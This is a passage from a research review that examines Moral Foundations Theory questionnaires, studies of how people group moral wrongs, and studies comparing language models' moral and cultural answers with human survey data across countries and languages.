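*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) reports a larger test, with 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. A six-factor model fitted the answers well (CFI 0.980). But when the researchers added individualizing and binding as two broader factors above the six, the two correlated at 0.97, so they were practically the same. The purity items were only loosely related to one another (reliability 0.58; the usual minimum is 0.70). Everyone took the questionnaire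 in English, which may have made the answers noisier.

Other recent studies mostly support the six narrower factors. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) found that they fit acceptably in Poland. Wild and colleagues also cite a study in the United States and Britain that split loyalty into loyalty to groups and loyalty to the nation, as the loadings in the 19-country data suggest. Musa and colleagues plan to test this seven-factor version and the two broader groups on about 1,000 Germans.

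The relationship between the two kinds of fairness also varies by country. Scores on equality and proportionality correlated at 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, where people who care about equal incomes also tend to want hard work rewarded, and at −0.04 in Belgium, where the two views are virtually unrelated. Across the 19 countries, equality was associated with left-wing politics and proportionality with right-wing politics, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

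### Harm and unfairness in Mongolia

Questionnaires like these measure what people value in general, not why they condemn a particular act. In their Mongolian study, Berniūnas and colleagues asked students about particular acts. Each student read two stories illustrating either one of the five original foundations or a convention. A student's answers fit the full moral pattern if the student called an act wrong regardless of authority and place. The researchers also asked whether the act harmed anyone and whether it was unfair to anyone.

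The researchers wanted to test a view defended by one of them, Paulo Sousa, that harm is a moral matter only when it is unjust. For example, a dentist who hurts a patient to repair a tooth does nothing wrong, but one who hurts a patient to steal a gold tooth acts wrongly.

| Domain and act | Gave full moral pattern | Of these, saw harm | Of these, saw unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: punching a stranger for fun | 34 of 43 | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
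| Harm: calling a new girl ugly | 35 of 43 | 34 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Fairness: never repaying a friend | 40 of 51 | 38 of 39 | 38 of 39 |
| Fairness: stealing a sheep | 35 of 51 | 32 of 35 | 32 of 35 |
| Authority: cleaning a toilet with the flag | 34 of 42 | 12 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Authority: using the Dalai Lama's picture as a target | 17 of 42 | 9 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Loyalty: marrying a Chinese man and giving up citizenship | 15 of 42 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
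| Loyalty: deserting fellow tribesmen in danger | 24 of 42 | 16 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| Purity: eating one's dead dog | 25 of 47 | 14 of 23 | 18 of 23 |
| Purity: relieving oneself in a temple | 29 of 47 | 22 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Convention: eating noodles by hand | 18 of 41 | 4 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Convention: calling a professor by the informal "you" | 23 of 41 | 15 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

(Some students skipped the last two questions.)

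Berniūnas and colleagues conclude that the students moralized all five domains. Among those who thought an act wrong, significantly more than half gave the full moral pattern for every story except the two about conventions. But about half the students saw nothing wrong with using the Dalai Lama's picture as a target or with giving up citizenship. Only the harm and fairness stories drew the moral pattern significantly more often than the convention stories. With about 40 students per set of stories, the study could easily have missed real differences, but the case for five moral domains is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

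The argument for reducing harm to fairness rests on a regression across all the stories. Students who saw unfairness were more likely to give the moral pattern, but seeing harm made no difference once the analysis controlled for unfairness. The researchers rightly call this evidence "not conclusive". Nearly everyone saw both harm and unfairness in the harm and fairness stories, so these stories can't show which one mattered. To separate them, researchers would need pairs of stories like the two dentists, in which the pain is the same but the justification differs.

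The flag case is harder to explain by reducing moral wrongs to either harm or unfairness. Of the 30 students whose answers fit the moral pattern and who answered both later questions, 14 saw neither harm nor unfairness. Some may have misread the question about another country, imagining a Mongolian there still using the Mongolian flag, so their answers may overstate how universal they thought the wrong was. Even so, these 14 students thought the act was wrong without seeing a victim.

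### What people expect of wrongdoers

People also have their own ideas about which wrongs go together. *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts* (Landy and Bartels, 2017) investigated these ideas through the predictions people make. Someone who learns that robins have a certain chemical in their brains will expect it in sparrows more than in geese, because robins and sparrows seem more alike. Similarly, if people group wrongs as individualizing and binding, they should expect a person who commits one individualizing wrong to commit other individualizing wrongs.

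In the first study, 372 Americans read about one act and estimated the chance that the same person would do another. For example, they judged how likely a queue-jumper was to drive past an injured man on an empty road. The acts covered six foundations, including liberty. The researchers matched the foundations for average wrongness and also included breaches of etiquette and morally neutral acts.

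Violations of care, fairness, loyalty and authority clustered together with bad manners, in a group Landy and Bartels call "propriety". Liberty and purity violations each clustered separately. Participants estimated the chance that someone who committed one kind of violation would also commit another. Averaged over both directions of prediction, their estimates were 56% for care and authority, 52% for care and fairness, and 45% for care and liberty. So they thought that someone who neglects an injured stranger is at least as likely to insult a boss as to cheat.

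Purity violations hardly formed a category. One purity violation led participants to expect another with a probability of only 36%, slightly less than the 38% between purity and authority. Within each of the other foundations, the probability was at least 60%.

Rarity explains some of this, because people seldom expect anyone to do something as unusual as writing erotic poetry about a cat. In the third study, Landy and Bartels therefore measured how much learning about one act raised people's estimate of the likelihood of another above its starting level. The new taxonomy still had a modest advantage, matching the judgments of 62% of participants more closely than the taxonomy based on Moral Foundations Theory did. The fourth study gave a much higher figure of 96%, but it did not correct for rarity.

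Defenders of Moral Foundations Theory reasonably reply that the theory is about what people value, not how they predict behaviour, and Landy and Bartels largely accept this. An observer may expect queue-jumpers to insult their bosses too, because both acts suggest a person who ignores rules, and still regard the acts as different kinds of wrong. The experiment also used the theory's own list of foundations, so its results could show a different grouping of those foundations but not a missing one, such as honesty. Landy and Bartels expect that purity might belong with propriety in cultures where purity rules govern everyday life, but they did not test this.

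### Several concerns or one?

Pluralists can point out that six factors fit better than one. In Ghana, the six-factor model had a CFI of 0.980, compared with 0.956 for the single-factor model. But Schein and Gray can accept that people have different values, because they claim that perceived harm explains why people condemn violations of those values. The MFQ-2 cannot test this claim because it has no questions about whether unchastity or disobedience hurts anyone. Even its care scale measures sympathy for people who suffer, not how readily respondents see suffering in a given act.

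For the same reason, the single clusters in 16 countries are not evidence for a harm dimension. They show that people who score high on one concern tend to score high on the others, which might reflect how seriously they take morality overall or just a habit of agreeing. Care was also not usually at the centre of these networks, since authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 of the 19 countries. The Mongolian stories are more direct evidence about the harm theory. The students who condemned the misuse of the flag without seeing harm are evidence against it, unless they had a harm in mind that they did not report.

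The survey of 60 societies by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, which tested the theory of morality as cooperation, recorded approval of the theory's seven kinds of cooperation but not how people group them. One society might treat respect for elders and help for relatives as a single duty, and another as two. To find out whether groupings differ, researchers would have to measure all seven kinds in many countries and test whether the same factors, loadings and intercepts recur. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) compares the MFQ-2 with the cooperation theory, but only in Turkey.

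Atari and colleagues criticise Curry's list for leaving out purity, which they consider an important concern outside the West. But the low reliability in Ghana, the deviant intercepts and the American predictions all suggest that "purity" may cover several concerns that don't belong together. For example, a Hindu rule about death pollution and a Catholic ideal of chastity may have little in common except that psychologists call both "purity".

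## Whose moral priorities do models' answers resemble?

Researchers have given language models the same questionnaires that they give people. The two most common are the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and ethics. The common phrase "Western bias" covers three different findings. A model's own answers may be closest to those of one population, such as Americans. If a user asks the model to answer as an Egyptian and then as a Belgian, the two sets of answers may differ less than those of real Egyptians and Belgians. And if a user asks it to answer as a thousand different Egyptians, nearly all the answers may agree. These faults can occur separately. For example, a model could imitate every country perfectly on request and still answer like an American when nobody names a country.

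### The model's own answers

Most of the early evidence came from models made in the United States. To find out whether Chinese models answer differently, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. They used the MFQ-2 and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which ask how far acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers compared its average answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the MFQ-2, and of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the survey questions.

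The researchers compared patterns of answers, not levels. They rescaled each person's and each model's ratings to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a habit of choosing high numbers for everything makes no difference. They then took the cosine of the angle between the two lists of ratings. After this rescaling, the cosine equals the ordinary correlation, so it is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

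All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese participants on both questionnaires. The difference in similarity was about 0.18 on the MFQ-2 and 0.30 on the survey. For Chinese-made models, this difference was only 0.03 smaller on the survey and not detectably smaller or larger on the MFQ-2. Telling a model that it was Chinese or American, or changing the language of the questions, also had only small effects.

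The care items explain about a third of the gap on the MFQ-2. Americans and models gave these items their highest ratings, while the Chinese participants gave them average ones. Leaving out any of the other five foundations did not narrow the gap. On the World Values Survey, the largest contributions came from homosexuality and casual sex, which the Chinese participants were less ready than the Americans to justify, and from corporal punishment and claiming benefits one is not entitled to, which they were readier to justify.

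Haslett and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible, because developers train assistants to be harmless and the care items are about suffering. Training data may also contribute, since about half the text on the web is in English and some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. These explanations are plausible, but developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to test them.

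In the MFQ-2 results, even the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This can happen if the Americans in the sample all follow much the same pattern while the Chinese participants' answers are more varied or noisier, since almost any sensible profile will then correlate better with the Americans. This effect probably explains some of the models' lean toward Americans, but not all of it, because Haslett and colleagues found that the lean was substantially larger for every model than for the Chinese average.

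Chinese models' results are more mixed on other measures. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares models with Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures, which cover such things as how readily people accept unequal power. Alibaba's Qwen matched the Chinese scores closely on every dimension, while DeepSeek often looked more like the American models. Haslett's study had found both companies' models closer to Americans. A model's country of origin and any single questionnaire are therefore both poor guides to which culture its answers resemble.

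"American" also needs some qualification. A model compared with only two populations has to be nearer to one of them, and it might be nearer still to a third, such as the Dutch. Models also don't answer like the average American. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate the wrongs in 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The scenes also include a version of Haidt's chicken story, with a frozen chicken.

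Compared with a nationally representative sample of Americans, the models on average rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. In Moral Foundations Theory, this pattern is typical of American liberals. The gap was largest for loyalty, perhaps because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. At almost every company, the more capable models' ratings differed more from the public's. The newest models in this study and Haslett's included GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the trend may have continued or reversed.

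More recent work supports the general lean but not precise comparisons between models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which summarises ten survey questions in two dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival (a concern with physical and economic security) to self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation. Two of the 12 models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half of the map.

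However, changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, rewording and random sampling together produced more variation than the differences between models. These results make it risky to say that one model is more Western than another. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models all lean the same way, because models that give similar answers will differ little compared with almost any noise.

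### Answering for other countries

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, looked for differences between countries in the answers of five small models. They took human data from the World Values Survey (19 topics in 55 countries) and from a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation (8 topics in 39 countries). For each country and topic, they measured how probable a model found two opposite sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". The model's score was

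s = log p(approving sentence) − log p(disapproving sentence),

averaged over five pairs of moral terms and two ways of phrasing the sentence. The researchers then compared these scores with the surveys in three ways.

The *variance comparison* measures how much the scores for a topic differ between countries. The table gives the average over all topics.

| Source of scores | World Values Survey topics | Pew topics |
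|---|---|---|
| People | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| OPT-125M | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Sex before marriage divided countries most in the World Values Survey, with a variance of 0.219, but no model's scores on that topic had a variance above 0.014. The models' scores also did not reliably vary more on the topics that divide people more. Qwen's and BLOOM's scores ranked homosexuality among the topics on which countries agree most.

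To compare the *clustering of countries*, the researchers grouped countries by their survey answers and again by a model's scores, then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two groupings matched. Across all the World Values Survey topics, Qwen scored 0.29, while the other models scored about chance, between −0.07 and 0.03. Qwen lost this advantage on the Pew topics, where it scored −0.02 and no model scored above 0.13.

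The *direct comparison prompts* stated that people in two countries judge a topic either similarly or dissimilarly, and the researchers checked which statement the model rated as more probable. They drew the countries from the two groups whose judgments of that topic were furthest apart. Every model was right about half the time, no better than chance, and GPT-2 Large gave almost the same answer for every pair.

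Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models compress cultural differences. The variances in the table are weak evidence for this, because the models' scores are differences between log probabilities, which have no natural conversion to a survey's scale. If all of a model's scores doubled, its variance would quadruple without any change in which countries it treated as alike. The survey variances may also be too high, because the researchers counted a missing answer as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so a country where many people refused to answer would look stricter than it is. The clusters and direct comparisons do not depend on the models' scale, but they show that these models largely failed to identify which countries differ, not that they identified the differences but understated them. This is unsurprising for such small models, the oldest of which date from 2019.

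The team's second study, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues' *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), covered 20 models up to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.50 on the World Values Survey topics and 0.62 on the Pew topics, while Llama 2 70B's correlated negatively with both. But each correlation pooled all countries and topics. A model that gave every country identical scores, but rated divorce as more justifiable than theft, would still correlate positively with the surveys, because people in most countries agree with that ranking. GPT-4o may therefore have been better at predicting what people everywhere condemn without being any better at predicting how countries differ.

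In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) as someone from each of the 19 countries in Atari's survey, 50 times per country. Münker concludes that the models' answers show less moral diversity than people's do, and that larger models are not consistently better. On average, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters came closer to people's answers than the version with 72 billion.

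Some of the reported distances between models and people exceed 4, which is impossible for an average gap on a scale from 1 to 5, so at best only their order is informative. Even the order may reflect how people use the scale. Japan was the worst match overall, but it also had the lowest human ratings on five of the six foundations, so a model that gives high ratings for every country will seem especially inaccurate for Japan. The smaller Mistral model was instead closest to Japan and furthest from Egypt, where human ratings were highest.

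Münker also tested whether each model's answers differed between countries by more than chance. The smaller Mistral model's answers did on only 2 of the 36 items. The larger Mistral and the two Qwen models' answers did on 32 to 34 items, so the country did affect these three models' answers. But the tests don't show whether the differences were large enough or in the right direction. When a model gives almost the same answers each time it is asked about a country, even a tiny difference between two countries will count as significant.

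In a larger comparison, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*) asked GPT models to estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries and compared the estimates with a survey of 93,198 people. The models systematically overestimated care and underestimated purity. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), a conference abstract on the same research, reports that the estimates were more accurate for Western societies and that the models stereotyped other societies, especially in the Middle East. Models' own answers also lean toward care and away from purity, so a model's own priorities may influence its estimates of other people's.

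How closely a model's answers match those of a country's people depends partly on how researchers ask. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models and measured the gap between each answer and the distribution of people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's average gap was 0.34 with no country named, 0.31 when it answered as if it were from a given country, and 0.27 when it predicted how someone from there would answer. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was no better than role play. So a model that plays an Egyptian badly may still have information about Egyptians that it would give if asked differently. The gap could not have reached zero, because a single answer cannot match the answers of people who disagree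 with each other.

The strongest evidence against general compression comes from newer models. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash what share of adults in each of 40 countries would choose each answer to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. With no country named, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

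To measure compression, Daryani and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each model's positions for the 40 countries by that of the survey positions. A ratio below 1 means that the model places countries too close together. Of the eight ratios (four models on two dimensions), only three were clearly below 1: Claude's on both dimensions (0.65 and 0.88) and Qwen's on self-expression (0.77). Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries that the models placed least accurately.

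The same models did understate change over time. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, they captured only 45 to 68% of the movement.

The claim that language models flatten the differences between countries therefore needs qualification. It fits the older models better, although companies have already released successors even to some of the models that Daryani and colleagues tested. But the map combines happiness, trust and national pride with views on religion and abortion, so a model could place Egypt correctly on it and still underestimate how much Egyptians care about purity.

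### Disagreement within a country

A model that gets every national average right may still leave out the disagreement within each country. Some social scientists use models to simulate survey respondents, called "silicon samples", in place of real ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of generating such samples with World Values Survey data from Singapore. On average, the simulated answers had only 23 or 24% of the standard deviation of the real ones. Answers about homosexuality were an exception, with roughly two-thirds of the human variation, possibly because Singaporeans' disagreement about it is so well known.

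This matters because people in one country can differ a great deal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that, for everyday requests to an assistant, preferences varied widely within each country, and the two dimensions of the cultural map did not explain differences in preference between countries. The models' responses were mostly secular-rational and self-expressive. A user who dislikes these responses may therefore also disagree with many neighbours.

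When a model isn't asked to play different people, its repeated answers vary because the program picks tokens partly at random. Fifty runs are therefore more like one person answering 50 times than like 50 people, so a lack of variation between them is not evidence that the model ignores minorities.

### Weights without categories

The MFQ-2 can show that care counts for more than purity in a model's answers, if the result holds when the wording changes. It can also show that the model's order of priorities is more like one population's than another's, although the doubts about comparing purity scores between countries apply here too. But the questionnaire fixes the six categories and the items in each, so models that sort wrongs differently can get the same scores. Suppose two models have the same six scores, including averages of 4.5 on care and 2 on purity. One might treat unchastity as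 a separate but trivial kind of wrong. The other might have no such category and rate the purity items low because they describe nobody being hurt.

Because thousands of human respondents differ from one another, researchers can check whether survey items cluster as expected. Studies of models have seldom done this. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that earlier work treated survey answers as independent and ignored the correlations between them. Kirgis correlated the foundations across the 21 models and found that models stricter about loyalty tended to be stricter about authority and purity too. Care and fairness, which the theory also groups together, were not strongly correlated. But these correlations describe how models differ from one another, not how any one model sorts wrongs, and models from the same company tend to be alike. Correlating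 one model's answers across 19 national personas would show which concerns the model predicts will occur together in a country, which may not be how it groups them itself.

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate only how justifiable an act is, so their answers reveal even less about categories. The Pew survey let people answer "not a moral issue", but in their second study Mohammadi and colleagues coded this answer as 0, halfway between "morally acceptable" and "morally unacceptable". A country where everyone thinks drinking alcohol is outside morality would therefore get the same score as one where half the people condemn it and half approve.

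## Does a model judge wrongs differently in another language?

If a model had learned each culture's moral scheme from that culture's texts, it should apply a different scheme when the language changes. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, call this the intuitive hypothesis. It is convenient to test because a researcher can translate a dilemma without changing its facts or mentioning a country.

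There is some reason to expect the hypothesis to hold, since *x1* (2026) reports that models recalled a culture's norms more accurately when they reasoned in a language associated with it. But a language is an imperfect stand-in for a culture. Spanish texts come from many countries, and some Hindi text on the web is translated from English. *MET* (2026), which trained models on moral dilemmas in six languages, found that improvements carried over between languages with similar structures, not between languages of similar cultures. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts and found that the language did not reliably produce the style of thinking expected of its speakers. It suggests that a model's internal relations between concepts stay much the same across languages.

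Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various acts are, using the World Values Survey's wording in the languages of each country's survey. The model's answers varied by language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's answers do. In every language, the model almost always condemned fare-dodging, tax cheating and bribery. Some of this uniformity comes from the study's design, since two countries that share a language necessarily get the same answers.

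### Separating the story from the reasoning

A model that reads a story in Chinese usually reasons about it in Chinese too. If its verdict differs from its verdict on the English version, it may have understood the story differently or reasoned about it differently. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these two effects by also testing mixed cases, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

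Li and colleagues used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took another 1,048 from a Chinese collection and rewrote them in the same first-person form. Language models translated each set into the other language. The researchers tested 13 models, nine of them in all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language. Of the other four, two would not reason in Chinese and two produced no separate reasoning.

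The table gives the percentage of Reddit dilemmas in which one model, Magistral, judged that the poster had acted wrongly.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 46.3 | 29.9 |
| Story in Chinese | 46.5 | 38.5 |

To measure the effect of the reasoning language, Li and colleagues average the absolute differences within the two rows, which gives (16.4 + 8.0) / 2 = 12.2 percentage points. The same calculation on the columns gives the effect of the story language, (0.2 + 8.6) / 2 = 4.4 points.

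Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report average effects of 7.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for story language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese ones. However, the rates they list for each model imply averages of about 11 and 7 points for the Reddit dilemmas and 6 and 2 for the Chinese ones. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of averages, but the discrepancy weakens the claim that it matters twice as much.

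The claim is also about overall severity, not how many verdicts change. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing either the story language or the reasoning language reversed about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language reversed 16% and changing the reasoning language reversed 13%. Many of the story-language reversals cancel out, because a model becomes harsher on some posters and more lenient toward others. Reasoning in Chinese shifts verdicts more consistently toward leniency. About two-thirds of the Reddit verdicts it reversed went from condemning the poster to excusing them.

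Li and colleagues set the reasoning language with an instruction such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This gives the model a persona as well as a language, and the persona may account for part of the effect. When given the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese, Baidu's Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it condemned 43.6% of the posters under that instruction and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese, so something other than the language of its reasoning must have caused the difference. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instructions, the effect of reasoning language was only about one and a half times that of story language.

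In a small trial with 30 stories and three models, Li and colleagues told the models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. This removed 12% to 33% of the reversals. Another possible explanation is that the models deliberated less in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long in characters, though this is partly because Chinese script is compact. Translation is a less likely explanation, since the result was similar when Google Translate produced the Chinese stories.

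### Leniency, weights or categories?

A model's verdicts can differ in another language because it is more or less lenient, gives the categories different weights, or sorts wrongs into different categories. The invented figures below show how likely, in per cent, a model might be to condemn three acts.

| | Insulting one's father | Insulting one's boss | Breaking a promise to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
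| In English | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| In Chinese, if only leniency changes | 43 | 43 | 25 |
| In Chinese, if authority gains weight | 75 | 75 | 40 |
| In Chinese, if authority splits in two | 75 | 60 | 40 |

If the model only becomes more lenient, the odds of condemnation fall by the same factor for every act (here they halve). If it gives authority more weight, the odds change together for the two insults and stay the same for the broken promise. If the category splits, the odds for the two insults change differently. One such pair would be weak evidence of a split, because the model might just be especially strict about fathers. But if the odds changed together across dozens of family cases and stayed the same across dozens of workplace cases, it would be reasonable to infer that the model treats the two groups as different kinds of wrong in Chinese.

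Li and colleagues can distinguish leniency from weights with a logistic regression. Five language models first scored each dilemma on the six foundations of the MFQ-2. The scores run from −2, if the poster acts against the concern, to +2, if it is the poster's main principle, and Li and colleagues took the median of the five. They then fitted this equation to each model's verdicts in each combination of languages:

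log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + Σ β_d m_d

P is the probability that the model condemns the poster, and m_d is the dilemma's score on foundation d. The intercept β₀ measures the model's general severity, and each β_d measures how strongly foundation d affects the verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4, with the Reddit stories and reasoning in English, β₀ was −0.316 and the weight for care was −1.022. If a dilemma scores 0 on every foundation, the model has a 42% chance of condemning the poster. With the other scores still at 0, that chance falls to 21% if the care score is +1 and rises to 67% if it is −1.

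The intercept changed more with the reasoning language than with the story language. The order of the seven weights was fairly stable. Their average rank correlation between language conditions was 0.88, roughly the value that results when three pairs of adjacent weights swap ranks. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

Li and colleagues also describe three cases where they say the language of reasoning triggered different moral frameworks. In one, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. In English, a model condemned her for imposing on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it defended her right as a homeowner to set rules and mentioned awkwardness in Chinese family culture. This looks more like a change in how the model classified the dispute than a change in leniency. But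 they picked the cases because the verdicts reversed and the foundation scores shifted a lot, so the cases can't show how often this happens. The story and the reasoning also changed language together in each case, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

The stable priorities are only as trustworthy as the foundation scores, which language models assigned. Two bilingual team members also scored 40 deliberately hard cases. The rank correlation between their average scores and the models' was 0.65 for care, 0.20 for authority and −0.27 for equality. The care weight is therefore fairly meaningful, but the authority and equality weights may not measure what their names suggest.

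### Two kinds of authority

Li and colleagues found a possible seventh category when the authority scores differed unexpectedly between the two sets of dilemmas. The Reddit disputes over authority were mostly about parents, siblings and in-laws, while the Chinese ones were mostly about workplaces and public institutions. Confucian ethics has separate terms for the duty owed to family (*xiao*) and loyalty to an institution (*zhong*), but the standard authority foundation combines the two.

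They had a language model label each dilemma as a matter of family authority, institutional authority or both, and moved the dilemma's authority score into the matching new category. To see whether this improved the regression's predictions, they calculated how often it gives a randomly chosen condemned poster a higher probability of condemnation than a randomly chosen excused one. The figure rose from 0.764 to 0.768 when the story and reasoning were both in English, and from 0.778 to 0.782 when both were in Chinese.

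The gain is very small and the same in both languages. If writing in Chinese led the models to use a Confucian scheme, splitting authority should have helped more with the Chinese verdicts. Li and colleagues also split only authority, so dividing care into care at home and care at work might have helped just as much. The weights don't look especially Confucian either. When the Reddit stories and the reasoning were both in Chinese, eight of the nine models were slightly harsher, rather than more lenient, toward posters guided by family authority.

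The split is more interesting as a hypothesis about people's categories than as a finding about models. *Zhong* is a kind of loyalty, which Moral Foundations Theory treats as separate from authority. A Confucian scheme might therefore group obedience to an employer with loyalty to the firm, and separate both from obedience to a father. Li and colleagues could not have detected this because they divided the authority scores but not the loyalty scores.

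The two sets of dilemmas differ in the kind of text as well as in culture. One consists of informal posts by people describing their own lives, and the other of edited scenarios from a test collection. Reddit users may write about parents, and test writers about employers, for reasons unrelated to Confucian values. Comparing languages within one set avoids this problem, but the contrast that led to the split was between the sets.

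### Different verdicts, similar reasons

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of its four collections of dilemmas were translated from English and one from Chinese. Speakers of each language wrote and judged the dilemmas in the fourth, UniMoral. The models' verdicts on the same dilemma often differed between languages.

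UniMoral is the best test of the hypothesis, because it compares a model's answers in each language with the judgments of people who speak it. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. So even when the models answered in people's own language, they agreed less with speakers of the other five languages than with English speakers. But the models were mostly choosing between two actions, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The Hindi score is below that, which probably reflects trouble with the task, including answers in an unusable form, more than a different view of right and wrong.

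Farid and colleagues then examined the explanations that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts. A second model estimated how much each explanation relied on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for overall welfare, carried the most weight in five of the six languages, between 38% and 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, carried the most, at 38%. Explanations based on divine command were rare in every language, at 3% or less. Farid and colleagues conclude that language changes a model's verdicts much more than its reasoning.

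Like the stable weights in Li's study, this counts against the idea that each language has its own moral scheme. However, the prompts may have produced some of the convergence. For several of the collections, the prompts in every language specified which approach to use, such as utilitarianism or justice. A model instructed to reason as a utilitarian will give utilitarian explanations in both Arabic and Russian.

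Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of another model, OLMo-2, for phrases that appear in its answers. About 89% of the web pages that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese, though such matches don't show which texts shaped the answers. They infer that similar moral reasoning can arise from different texts, but they had analysed Qwen's reasoning, not OLMo's. Text in a language also need not express its speakers' morality. For example, the pages that most often matched the Chinese answers included essay-writing services and articles on video-game design.

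The list of frameworks also limits the conclusion. Nearly all ten are standard positions in Western philosophy, such as social contract theory and natural law, and none is Confucian or Hindu. If Qwen, answering in Chinese, had excused a son because of *xiao*, the second model would have had to label that reasoning as deontology, care ethics or another framework on the list.

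## How are kinds of wrong arranged inside a model?

A model's hidden states may arrange wrongs differently from the verdicts and explanations it gives. Several teams have searched hidden states for categories from psychology, most often those of Moral Foundations Theory. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each.

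### A direction for each foundation

Yu and colleagues began with vignettes that psychologists had written to illustrate one foundation each. In one for care, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini then wrote more vignettes in the same style, until each of the five original foundations had more than 200. For comparison, another 216 described breaches of social norms.

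The researchers fed each vignette to a model and recorded the hidden state at the last token in every layer. For each layer, they computed a direction from two averages:

v = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

Here μ_A is the average hidden state for, say, the care vignettes, and μ_B is the average for the comparison vignettes. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction of length 1.

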